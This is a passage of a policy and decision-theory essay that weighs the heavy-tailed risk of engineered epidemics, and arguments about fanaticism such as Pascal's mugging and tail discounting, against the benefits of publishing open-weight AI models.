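Historical epidemics appear to have a very heavy tail. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The average death toll was 4.9 million and the median was 76,000. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, they estimated a tail parameter of 1.62, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.6.

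An epidemic can't kill more people than there are, so they also applied a formula that barely changes death tolls far below the world's population, which they set at 7.7 billion, but greatly increases those close to it. A toll of 100 million becomes 100.7 million, while 7 billion becomes about 18.5 billion. They fitted the power law to the adjusted data and then reversed the formula. This gave an average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. The higher figure allows for epidemics larger than any so far.

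If the epidemics in the survey had that average toll, the extra 1.2 percentage points would mean about 240,000 expected deaths a year. This estimate is somewhat too high because the survey also counts epidemics with 100,000 to 200,000 deaths.

The exponent is very uncertain. Only about 25 epidemics were above the threshold, and the standard error gives a rough 95 percent range of 0.4 to 1.7, which includes both exponents in the worked example. Cirillo and Taleb changed each historical toll at random by up to 20 percent, 10,000 times, and consistently found an exponent below 1. That is a good test of whether errors in old records matter, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having so few large epidemics.

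*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) showed that a lognormal distribution fits the same data about as well as Cirillo and Taleb's power law. A power law was adequate only for the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 350,000 deaths. The estimated exponent also rose with the threshold, as it would if the data were lognormal. Corral stresses that a lognormal has a finite mean, which makes it very different in theory from Cirillo and Taleb's power law.

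The choice makes little difference to expected deaths. Corral's fitted values imply an average toll of about 25 million, but more than half of that comes from impossible tolls above the world's population. After capping tolls at 8 billion and counting only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, the average is still about 25 million. Multiplying that by the survey's 1.2 percent gives roughly 300,000 expected deaths a year.

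*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) uses a larger record of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. The analysis stops in 1945 because vaccines and treatments ended many later epidemics. For the 182 epidemics with enough information, the paper calculates intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world's population, and finds an exponent of 0.71. This is not directly comparable with an exponent for total deaths, because an epidemic that lasts ten years has a tenth of the intensity of one that kills the same number in a single year. The two studies also share many epidemics, so their agreement on a heavy tail is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

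The shape of the tail and the frequency of epidemics are separate questions. Marani and colleagues originally estimated that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would occur about once every 400 years at the recent rate of outbreaks. In the corrected paper, the interval is 879 years, but the tail exponent is still 0.71. Even a very heavy tail adds few expected deaths if the epidemics that could reach it are rare enough.

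### Growth and control

Exponential growth may explain why death tolls differ so much between epidemics. A toll that starts at one death and grows continuously at 10 percent a day reaches about 22,000 after 100 days. At 15 percent a day, it reaches about 3.3 million. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that growth rates can have a thin tail even when death tolls have a very heavy one.

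The death toll follows a power law if the chance that the growth rate exceeds z is e^(−λz), where a larger λ makes fast growth rarer. After t days of growth at a rate r, the toll is e^(rt), so the chance that it exceeds x is x^(−λ/t). The exponent is λ/t, so halving the time an epidemic grows unchecked doubles the exponent. A rise from 0.5 to 1 would cut the expected deaths in the table from 340,000 to 14,000, not counting the further reduction from outbreaks that would no longer reach 100,000 deaths.

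Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or change their behaviour, so this is only a rough model. It still gives a reason to expect early detection and faster vaccines to reduce expected deaths by much more than they reduce the number of outbreaks.

### Terrorist attacks have a thinner tail

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, analysed 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. A power law with a tail exponent of about 1.4 fitted well for attacks that killed at least 10 people. They report 2.4 because they use the exponent for the probability of each exact toll, which is 1 higher than the exponent for the probability of exceeding that toll.

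They tested the method by removing the New York attack of 11 September 2001 from the data and estimating how likely an attack at least that deadly had been. The largest remaining attack killed about 500 people, less than a fifth as many as the New York attack. The estimated chance over the whole period ranged from 11 percent with a lognormal tail to 35 percent with a power law, so the attack was not a statistical outlier. The data could not show which model fit better. The choice of tail model therefore changed the estimate about threefold, even with a large dataset.

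If the survey's epidemics followed an exponent of 1.4, they would kill 350,000 people on average, and the extra risk would mean about 4,200 expected deaths a year. The epidemic record implies roughly 240,000 to 300,000 expected deaths a year. Most of the hundredfold range in the worked example therefore depends on which history is the better guide to an engineered outbreak.

Neither is a close match. A bomb kills people near it, but a contagious disease can keep spreading long after the attack, so the sizes of bombings are probably a poor guide to how large an engineered epidemic could become. The terrorism data also include few biological attacks of any size. In a 2014 *Rejoinder* to comments on the paper, Clauset and Woodard suggest that much smaller events can help estimate the odds of large ones. That is reasonable if the same process produces small and large events, but doubtful for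 a weapon that may either fail completely or start a pandemic.

Even within terrorism, the exponent varies. For attacks where the attacker and target came from different countries, it was about 0.9, low enough to make the average infinite without a cap. Attacks with unconventional weapons also had a heavier tail than those with guns, knives and explosives. Using the exponent for all attacks could therefore understate the danger from the few groups most likely to attempt larger attacks.

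The epidemic record is a better guide to how diseases spread, but it contains only natural outbreaks, many from before modern medicine. An attacker might choose a more dangerous virus than would emerge naturally, or one that fails to spread outside a laboratory. Governments might also respond faster to a suspected attack than earlier societies did to plague. These differences could make the tail heavier or thinner, and there are no data on engineered epidemics to show which.

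### When the tail changes the decision

The table shows the share of the survey's 1.2 points that open weights would have to cause for expected harm to equal the yearly benefit. In each range, the lower figure is for a life valued at $10 million and the higher figure is for a life valued at $1 million.

| Yearly benefit of open weights | Tail exponent 1.5 | Tail exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.23 billion, the most that present users are estimated to save | 3–34% | 0.04–0.4% |
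| $24.8 billion, the estimated potential savings | 69%, or impossible at $1 million per life | 0.7–7% |
| $100 billion | Impossible at either value | 3–29% |

If the benefit is only what users save now, the expected harm from open weights appears to outweigh it even with the thinner tail, once open weights account for about a third of the risk. If the benefit is the potential savings of $24.8 billion, publication is usually better with the thinner tail, but restriction is better with the heavier one if open weights cause more than 7 percent of the added risk. In many of the cases in between, the answer depends on the tail exponent.

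### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In climate economics, Martin Weitzman took the argument about heavy tails much further. He argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that expected losses can become infinite under fairly ordinary assumptions, a result known as the dismal theorem.

The model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. It asks how much people should give up now to guarantee one extra unit of consumption later:

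amount worth giving up = β × average of C^(−η)

- C is future consumption after any climate damage, as a multiple of present consumption.
- η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people become richer.
- β reduces the value of things that people have to wait for.

If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. When consumption growth follows a bell curve with a known spread, large falls are so unlikely that the average value of an extra dollar stays finite.

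Weitzman points out that nobody knows the spread, so people have to estimate it from limited experience, which contains few or no catastrophes. The true spread may be larger than it looks, and allowing for that gives the distribution a heavier tail. Each further halving of consumption still makes an extra dollar four times as valuable, but the probability of consumption falling that low eventually shrinks by much less than a factor of four. The average value of an extra dollar then has no limit, and people should apparently give up almost everything to protect against the worst outcomes.

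More data do not remove the infinite loss, because any finite number of observations leaves some uncertainty about the spread. The theorem also assumes that consumption can fall toward zero and that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as it does. Nordhaus (2010) replied that the infinite loss arises only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion, which weakens any claim that the theorem applies automatically to every disaster.

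Weitzman did not think anyone should act on an infinite estimate of the loss. To keep it finite, he proposed a parameter like the value of a statistical life, but for the survival of civilisation or the natural world. He accepted that the answer then depends heavily on that parameter. In a later reply, Weitzman (2011) said he was more committed to the basic ideas about catastrophic uncertainty than to his particular formulation.

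Limiting how far consumption can fall in the model does not solve the problem, because the result depends heavily on the limit and no data can determine it. Suppose, for illustration, that η is 2 and there is a 1 in a million chance that consumption falls to the limit. If the limit is 1 percent of today's consumption, an extra dollar at that level is worth 10,000 times as much as it is today, and the outcome adds 0.01 to the average. If the limit is 0.01 percent, the outcome adds 100, which is 10,000 times as much.

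Expected deaths from an epidemic cannot be infinite, since the population is finite, but they can be just as sensitive to the cap. Consider the case with an exponent of 0.5:

- If governments could stop any epidemic before it killed more than 80 million people, expected deaths would fall from 340,000 to about 34,000 a year.
- If every toll above 8 billion counts as human extinction instead of being excluded, they rise to about 680,000.
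- If extinction is also 100 times worse than 8 billion deaths because it prevents future generations, it alone adds the equivalent of 34 million deaths a year.

With an exponent of 1.5, the lower cap changes the total by only about 3 percent, and the hundredfold penalty for extinction adds the equivalent of about 400 deaths. The value of humanity's future therefore matters much more with a heavy tail. Whether such small chances of extinction should have so much influence is a question about fanaticism, separate from the statistics.

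### Caution without a heavy tail

Great caution can be optimal in an economic model even when its probabilities are known and its tail is not heavy. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers how many years to use an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly chance of human extinction.

The optimal stopping point is where the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals growth divided by risk. Here that ratio is 10. Jones puts the current value for Americans at about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. This value rises as people become richer, so at some point further growth is no longer worth the risk.

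How soon that happens depends on γ, which means the same as η in Weitzman's model. With γ = 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. The value of life then reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and means accepting a 33 percent chance of extinction. With γ = 2, consumption needs to grow by only 57 percent, so the AI should run for about 4.5 years, with a total extinction risk of about 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, nobody should use the AI at either value of γ.

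Even unlimited consumption would not change the conclusion much. When γ is 2 and present consumption equals 1, well-being in the model is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. Well-being is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so unlimited consumption would raise it by only a sixth, while extinction would lose all 6 units.

A second model compares a one-time extinction risk with a future in which consumption would have grown by 2 percent a year anyway. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth accepting.

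| Result of using the AI | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

Jones cautions that these numbers illustrate the forces involved and do not settle whether to stop AI. The model does not compare open and closed weights. It also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, though many people think extinction is worse.

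Diminishing returns matter little for the savings measured so far. Spread over 8 billion people, $24.8 billion is about $3 each, which is too small to change how much another dollar is worth to most of them. Diminishing returns do matter for claims that open-weight AI would make everyone many times richer. The model also gives a reason to value savings in poor countries more, since an extra dollar is worth more to people who have less.

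### Benefits can have an upper tail too

The last row of the table shows the kind of benefit most likely to offset a catastrophe. Longer life loses value more slowly than extra consumption does, and Jones notes that lower mortality is measured in the same units as extinction risk. A rare medical discovery could therefore contribute much of the average benefit from open models, just as a rare pandemic could contribute most of the average harm.

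At the 1 percent yearly death rate that Jones uses, about 80 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Discoveries that halved the rate would prevent or postpone 40 million deaths a year. If open weights brought those discoveries forward by one month, they would prevent or postpone about 3.3 million deaths. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing this would nearly offset the 3,600 expected deaths in the thin-tailed example. Offsetting 340,000 expected deaths would require a chance of about 1 in 10.

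No study provides either probability, but leaving this possibility out biases the comparison. The savings measured on OpenRouter come from routine use and exclude rare discoveries, while the average harm they are compared with includes rare pandemics.

But the upper tail of medical benefits is probably shorter than the tail of harm. If open weights bring a discovery forward by only a year, even preventing every death in that year would save about 80 million people, 1 percent of the number of people extinction would kill.

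Long-term thinking can also favour accepting more risk. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and γ = 2, giving more weight to future people lowers the acceptable extinction risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI leaves the death rate unchanged, but raises it from about 30 to 91 percent if AI halves the death rate, because every later generation also lives longer. The second result supports open weights only if withholding them would permanently prevent the medical gains, rather than delay them by a few months.

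Safety research may have the longest upper tail of any benefit because it could help prevent human extinction, but open weights could also make extinction more likely.

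## Whether letting the tail decide is fanaticism

When rare pandemics account for most of the expected harm from open weights, a critic can object that the comparison is fanatical because it lets a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweigh any ordinary benefit. This objection is weak against the forecasts of engineered epidemics, which involve yearly chances of roughly 0.1 to 1 percent and at most 8 billion deaths, but strong against arguments that multiply one release's tiny effect on the probability of human extinction by the number of people who might ever live.

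### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a robber who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life. Multiplied by its probability, that reward is an expected gain of 100 happy days, which is more than the one day Pascal would give up, so he hands over the wallet.

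Pascal loses his wallet because he always chooses the option with the highest expected value and thinks each extra happy day is worth as much as the last. However unlikely he thinks the mugger is to keep his promise, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make up for the low probability.

Pascal could escape the mugger's argument if he found larger promises much less credible. He does this with money earlier in the dialogue, when he doubts that the mugger has 20,000 livres. Epidemics with a tail exponent above 1 are similar, because the largest tolls are so unlikely that they add little to the average. But Pascal gives the mugger the same 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping any magical promise, however extravagant.

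Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) defines fanaticism as the claim that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V so large that a chance ε of V (and otherwise nothing) is better than v for certain. For losses, this means that any fixed loss is worth accepting to avoid a tiny chance of a large enough disaster.

The definition of fanaticism covers every probability above zero, so a fanatic would pay as much to avoid a 1 in a trillion chance of a bad enough outcome as someone else would pay to avoid a 1 percent chance of death. Paying to avoid the 1 percent chance does not by itself make someone a fanatic.

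### The devil's tickets

Fanaticism is harder to reject than it sounds, because every alternative has a serious drawback. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates this with a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by 0.1 percent. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than 1 chance in 10^21 of living another 10^50,000 years, and dies that night.

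The general argument has four steps:

1. Start with any good outcome that is certain.
2. Suppose a large enough increase in the prize always makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
3. Repeat the trade until the probability is as small as you like. Each new gamble is better than the one before.
4. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The final long shot is therefore better than the certain outcome.

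Accepting all four steps commits a person to what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, which is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism. Rejecting step 2 is timidity, the view that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability. Rejecting step 4 means denying that "better than" is transitive.

Few people want to give up transitivity. Someone who prefers each new ticket to the last, but the first ticket to the final one, has circular preferences. Gustafsson (2022) explains in *Money-Pump Arguments* how a trader could exploit such a person by offering a series of swaps that each look like an improvement, and charging a small fee for the swap that leads back to the first ticket.

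Losing a wallet is not the only problem with recklessness. Suppose a gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, which is more than any prize it can give, so a player who maximizes expected value would always want to swap the winnings for another play, even before seeing what they had won. Beckstead and Thomas show that a similar problem arises for reckless theories in general, not only for those based on expected value.

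They also show that a reckless person will prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite one. They imagine a future society that could use its resources either to build an excellent world or to search for a way to create infinite value. Its members are almost certain that the search will fail, and they are right. If they are reckless, they will probably keep searching anyway.

### Wilkinson's case for accepting fanaticism

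Wilkinson accepts that someone might reject step 2 and regard that as a small price. His further arguments are meant to raise the price.

Suppose a person thinks that a 1 in a trillion chance of saving lives, however many, is never better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. How does the same chance compare with saving one life for certain?

A person might prefer a long shot to saving one life, but prefer saving 1,000 lives to the same long shot with a prize 1,000 times larger. The ranking has reversed, although the two choices have the same structure and differ only in that the stakes are multiplied by 1,000. Wilkinson thinks this is irrational if every life counts equally.

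If a 1 in a trillion chance of a benefit, however large, is never better than saving one life for certain, or than any smaller certain benefit, there must be a sharp cutoff somewhere between 1 in a trillion and certainty. A chance just below the cutoff of even an enormous benefit would be no better than a chance just above it of a trivial one. If the cutoff were 10 percent, a 9.9999 percent chance of saving everyone alive would be no better than a 10 percent chance of curing one headache.

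Wilkinson also doubts the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, because people handle small probabilities badly. In experiments he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than one without any risk, and some would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. The yearly chance in the epidemic forecasts is also about 1 percent, so the feeling that it is too small to worry about may be the same mistake.

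Bradley Monton, a critic of fanaticism, objects that people live only once. Choosing the highest expected value produces good results on average over many gambles, but the most extreme gambles succeed so rarely that nobody lives long enough to benefit from the average. Wilkinson replies that the world's future depends on the choices of countless people, so the results can average out across all of them. This reply is reasonable for epidemics that kill thousands or even millions, but less convincing for extinction, since nobody would be left to benefit from the gambles that went well.

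### Ignoring very small probabilities

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Monton and Nicholas Smith have defended versions of this idea more recently. However, the version Smith seems to prefer does not rule out fanaticism, because whenever there are finitely many outcomes, it sets the cut-off below the probability of the least likely one.

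Smith argues that nobody can work out probabilities exactly, so a rule that lets people ignore impossible outcomes should also let them ignore nearly impossible ones. Wilkinson answers that this reasoning has no stopping point. If people may ignore outcomes with a probability below some small ε because a threshold of zero is too exact, they may also ignore outcomes below 2ε because a threshold of ε is too exact, and so on up to certainty.

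The rule also has trouble with choices that have many possible outcomes. Pruss (2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars from −1 up to some very large N. The game is clearly worth playing, but each result is so improbable that someone who ignores small probabilities has nothing left to consider. Death tolls raise the same problem. The chance that an epidemic kills any exact number of people, such as 10,000,001, is negligible, even though the chance of an epidemic is not.

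Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule with what they call tail discounting. They put outcomes in order from worst to best, ignore the worst ones up to a small total probability, and do the same with the best ones. The ignored outcomes are used only to break ties. This gives an answer in Pruss's game, but it has a sharp threshold. For losses, a chance of 8 billion deaths just below the threshold would count as better than a chance of one death just above it.

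In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that ignoring small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugger but does not justify ignoring the far future. Kosonen also considers one kind of money pump a difficult challenge for anyone who ignores small probabilities.

### Limiting how much value there can be

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to limit how good or bad things can be. Once a reward is near the limit, the mugger cannot make up for a low probability by promising more. Within expected value theory, this is the only way to avoid recklessness, but it makes the theory timid.

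Suppose value has an upper limit, and 10^10 extra years of happy life would take someone almost to it. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a coin toss. The first gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads but adds one second of misery on tails. If the limit is low enough, the first bet is better, because the extra second of misery matters more than the extra happy years.

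A limit on how bad things can be has stranger results. If 4 billion deaths were 99.5 percent as bad as the limit, a 99 percent chance of 8 billion deaths would be better than 4 billion deaths for certain. Beckstead and Thomas find this kind of risk seeking especially implausible.

The limit on total value also makes distant events matter. If the universe already contains so much happiness that its total value is near the limit, helping people today adds almost nothing. Wilkinson points out that this applies to the past too, so a government might have to find out how good life was in ancient Egypt before deciding whether to permit open weights.

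### Stochastic dominance

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) takes a different approach. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. Almost everyone accepts that an option is rationally better if it dominates. Tarsney proposes that it is rationally better only if it dominates.

On its own, this principle would rarely settle a choice between a safe gain and a long shot, because the safe option has a better chance of a modest gain and the long shot has a better chance of a huge one. Tarsney's insight is that the total value of the world also depends on many things the choice does not affect, and people are very uncertain about those. Call this background value B. The chance that the world's total value is at least u is then:

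- with a safe gain of v: the chance that B is at least u − v
- with a chance ε of a huge gain: about ε + (1 − ε) × the chance that B is at least u

The safe gain makes a difference only if the background value falls short of the level u by no more than v. If the background is uncertain over an enormous range, the chance that it lands in that narrow band is tiny. When that chance is small enough compared with ε at every u, the long shot dominates.

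Wilkinson gives a sufficient condition for dominance when people's uncertainty about the value of everything else in the universe follows a Cauchy distribution, a type of heavy-tailed bell curve. Half of such a distribution lies within one "scale" of its centre, and the condition is that the scale is at least v ÷ ε. The same reasoning works in reverse for losses, with v as the benefit of publishing and ε as the added chance of catastrophe. At $10 million per statistical life, the $24.8 billion in potential savings from open models equals about 2,500 lives. The condition then requires a scale of at least 2.5 million lives for an added chance of 1 in 1,000, and 2.5 trillion for a chance of 1 in a billion. If people's uncertainty does follow a Cauchy distribution, its scale could easily exceed 2.5 million lives. In that case, withholding dominates publishing at an added chance of 1 in 1,000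 if the possible catastrophe is large enough.

Tarsney's approach therefore supports taking moderately small risks seriously, but may not support doing the same for the most extreme long shots. Its drawback is that it often does not rank the options. When neither option dominates, Tarsney holds that neither is better, which Sempere (2022) calls absurd in *Infinite Ethics 101*. Sempere would use dominance only as a backup when expected values fail.

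Wilkinson uses the result to argue against people who reject fanaticism. Suppose their background uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley civilisation. Dominance can then require them to take a long shot, even though they know that if they spent years finding out exactly what happened there, they would reject it whatever they found. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism and concludes that people should accept fanaticism.

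Another response is to stop expecting one rule to work everywhere. Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024) that people can set formal decision theory aside when it leads to paradox, without being irrational. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, compares decision theories to classical mechanics, which works at ordinary speeds and fails at extreme ones. This is sensible, but it matters where a rule breaks down. If expected value is reliable for a 1 percent chance of 10 million deaths, the paradoxes are no reason to reject most calculations about engineered epidemics.

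### Is the probability tiny?

The yearly chances in the forecasts are about 13 orders of magnitude larger than Pascal's. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected AI to add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk. Even if open weights caused only a tenth of that increase, they would add a chance of about 1 in 830 each year. Over an 80-year life, a yearly chance of 0.1 percent adds up to nearly 8 percent, and 1 percent adds up to 55 percent.

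Safety regulators act on much smaller chances. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year for serious damage to a reactor's core. Aviation regulators want any failure that would destroy an airliner to be rarer than about once in a billion flight hours. These limits apply to one reactor or one hour of flight, so the risk across a whole industry is much larger. The limits show that regulators do not ignore a small risk just because each reactor or flight adds little to the total.

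The forecasts may still be badly wrong, but a poorly known probability is not necessarily tiny. The right response to weak evidence is to look for better evidence or to allow for the uncertainty. In the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, Pascal has no evidence of magic, whereas terrorists have tried to obtain biological agents and epidemics have killed millions.

The worst epidemics are less likely. With a tail exponent of 0.5, the survey's 1.2 percentage points imply a yearly chance of about 1 in 13,000 that AI adds an epidemic killing more than a billion people. With an exponent of 1.5, the chance is about 1 in 87 million, and epidemics of that size contribute less than 1 percent of expected deaths. In these examples, the worst epidemics account for most expected deaths only when they are not extremely improbable.

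### Is the stake unbounded?

Fanaticism requires losses that can grow without limit. If only people alive today count, the largest possible loss is 8 billion lives, so below some probability even a catastrophe that killed everyone would not outweigh a given benefit. For a benefit of $24.8 billion, or about 2,500 lives at $10 million each, that threshold is 1 in 3.2 million a year. At $1 million per life, it is 1 in 320,000.

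The threshold falls almost to zero if we count everyone who might ever live. Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, uses an estimate of ten quadrillion future people, based on a billion people living on Earth at any one time for a billion years. With that many lives, a 1 in 4 trillion chance of extinction would outweigh the $24.8 billion. The number of people is finite, so the argument is not strictly fanatical, but in practice it is almost the same.

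Someone can care about future generations without accepting such an argument. An extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 would be terrible whether or not future people count. The difficulty arises when a tiny probability matters only because of the number of future people.

### Does the answer survive without the worst outcomes?

A simple check is to see what remains without the worst 5 percent of epidemics. The table does this for the survey's added 1.2 points, counting the excluded epidemics as killing nobody.

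| Tail exponent | The worst 5% kill more than | Expected deaths per year, all epidemics | Expected deaths per year, without the worst 5% | Yearly loss without the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 740,000 | 3,600 | 2,300 | $2.3–23 billion |
| 1.0 | 2 million | 14,000 | 3,600 | $3.6–36 billion |
| 0.7 | 7 million | 80,000 | 7,300 | $7.3–73 billion |
| 0.5 | 35 million | 340,000 | 21,000 | $21–210 billion |

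Users today save at most $1.23 billion a year. If that is the benefit, the harm can still outweigh it in every row, so this part of the case for restriction does not depend on the extreme tail. For that to happen, open weights would have to cause between 5 and 54 percent of AI's added risk in the top row, and between 0.6 and 6 percent in the bottom row.

The result changes with the larger benefit of $24.8 billion, and often does depend on the tail. At $1 million per life, the benefit exceeds the loss in every row, even if open weights cause all of AI's added risk. At $10 million per life, the loss can exceed the benefit in the lower three rows. With an exponent of 0.5, however, open weights would have to cause at least 12 percent of the added risk for this to happen, compared with 0.7 percent when all epidemics count.

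That does not make the decision fanatical. The bottom row excludes epidemics that kill more than about 35 million people, slightly more than COVID-19 killed by Greenblatt's estimate. Under the survey's forecast, their combined yearly chance is about 1 in 1,700. Ignoring them would mean planning only for epidemics no worse than COVID-19.

Tail discounting is a different check because it removes the worst share of all possible outcomes, and years without an epidemic count toward that total. Removing the worst 5 percent of years would remove every epidemic in the forecast. Under that rule, few people would insure their homes against fire. The result would also depend on the period, since a 1.2 percent yearly chance of an epidemic becomes 11 percent over a decade. Beckstead and Thomas use a much lower threshold, 1 in 100,000, as an illustration. With an exponent of 0.5, applying that threshold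 to the added risk lowers expected deaths only from 340,000 to about 275,000 a year.

### One release and the end of humanity

Suppose a critic says that publishing a model raises the chance of human extinction by 1 in a trillion. If we count only people alive today, that is 0.008 expected deaths, a loss valued at $80,000 at most. If we count ten quadrillion future people, it is 10,000 expected deaths, a loss valued at up to $100 billion. The second figure exceeds every measured saving from open models, even though nobody could distinguish a risk that small from zero.

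Balfour's dialogue has the same structure. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that buying him a pint will save humanity from a plague, because the brewery also makes vaccines and needs another £2 for its electricity bill. The descendant gives the plague a 1 in a billion chance and the rest of the story 1 in a million. With ten quadrillion lives at stake, the pint would save ten lives in expectation. He then objects that humanity will almost certainly die out early anyway, which cuts the figure to a tenth of a life. That is still 2,000 days at the dialogue's 20,000 days per life (the dialogue gives 200), so he buys the pint.

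The mugger adds that every ordinary choice might slightly change the chance of extinction. Driving to one shop could mean colliding with a diplomat who is about to prevent a war. Pascal's descendant invents an equally strange story in favour of that shop, in which its calming blue packaging might keep a future leader from an impulsive decision. He hopes such stories cancel out, but the mugger replies that they are unlikely to cancel exactly, and with so many lives at stake, any difference decides the choice.

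Arguments about one model's effect on extinction have the same problem. If misuse of the model raises the chance of extinction by 1 in a trillion, but safety research on it lowers the chance by 2 in a trillion, publishing it gains 10,000 expected lives instead of losing them. No test of the model could establish either number, so a developer who wants to publish it can use this reasoning as easily as one who wants to withhold it.

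Greenblatt's argument about an AI takeover is less vulnerable than this to the charge of fanaticism, because neither its starting risk (about 30 percent) nor its stake (only the people alive today) is extreme.

Small risks from successive open-model releases add up, so a developer should not ignore a release just because its own effect is small. Kosonen rejects a similar argument about the far future. *Summary*, an outline of Kosonen's work, calls it the No Difference Argument: people should ignore their chance of affecting whether humanity survives because that chance is so low. People do not dismiss small effects in elections either. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* notes that few would describe voting as a case of Pascal's mugging, although one vote almost never changes the result.

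It is better to apply a probability threshold to a policy on open weights as a whole than to one release at a time, because a real risk that is negligible for each release can be significant across many. But the total is still unsupported if the estimates for individual releases have no evidence behind them.

### Giving catastrophes extra weight

Many people think a catastrophe deserves more weight than its expected deaths give it. They can hold this view without accepting fanaticism.

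The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed a precautionary principle for catastrophic harm. When regulators cannot assign reliable probabilities to a disastrous worst case, they should take special measures against it, while also considering the measures' drawbacks and any new risks they create. For open-weight models, the principle favours measures that reduce the worst risks while giving up little, such as better screening of DNA orders and a delay before developers publish models that could help novices in the laboratory. It offers little support for a ban on much weaker models, because the ban would sacrifice benefits and prevent almost no catastrophes. The principle also counts against withholding a model if that would block research likely to prevent a larger disaster.

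Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory makes the extra weight exact. A risk-averse person changes the probabilities with a function r, so that bad outcomes count for more. If publication leads either to a benefit or, with probability q, to a catastrophe, the weight on the catastrophe is:

weight = 1 − r(1 − q)

With r(p) = p², a rare catastrophe gets a weight almost exactly twice its probability. A 0.1 percent chance gets a weight of 0.1999 percent, so the benefit needed to justify publication roughly doubles. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this theory is still reckless if value has no upper limit, because every probability above zero keeps some weight. It avoids fanaticism here only because the number of people alive is limited.

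Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. In its strictest form, a person judges each option by the worst plausible probability. A milder form uses a weighted average of the worst and best plausible probabilities. Under both, poor evidence is itself a reason for caution, which suits a subject where forecasters' ranges are so wide.

The table shows the yearly benefit needed to justify publication under these rules in an invented example. In it, publishing weights adds an estimated 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 1 point. Sunstein's principle has no row because it does not specify exactly how much loss is acceptable to prevent a catastrophe.

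| Rule | At $10 million per life | At $1 million per life |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $25 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Risk-weighted utility, with r(p) = p² | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| Ambiguity aversion, half weight on each end of the range | $126 billion | $12.6 billion |
| Ambiguity aversion, worst plausible probability only | $250 billion | $25 billion |

If a life is valued at $1 million, a benefit of $24.8 billion would justify publication under the first three rules and fall just short under the last. At $10 million per life, it would fall just short under expected value and far short under the others. If the benefit is only the $1.23 billion that users save today, withholding is the better choice under every rule in the table.

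The table treats withholding the weights as safe, which favours restriction. If open weights might also prevent a catastrophe, a cautious person has to give that possibility extra importance as well. Someone who fears an AI takeover more than an epidemic, and thinks outside research on open models makes a takeover less likely, could apply any of these rules and favour publication.
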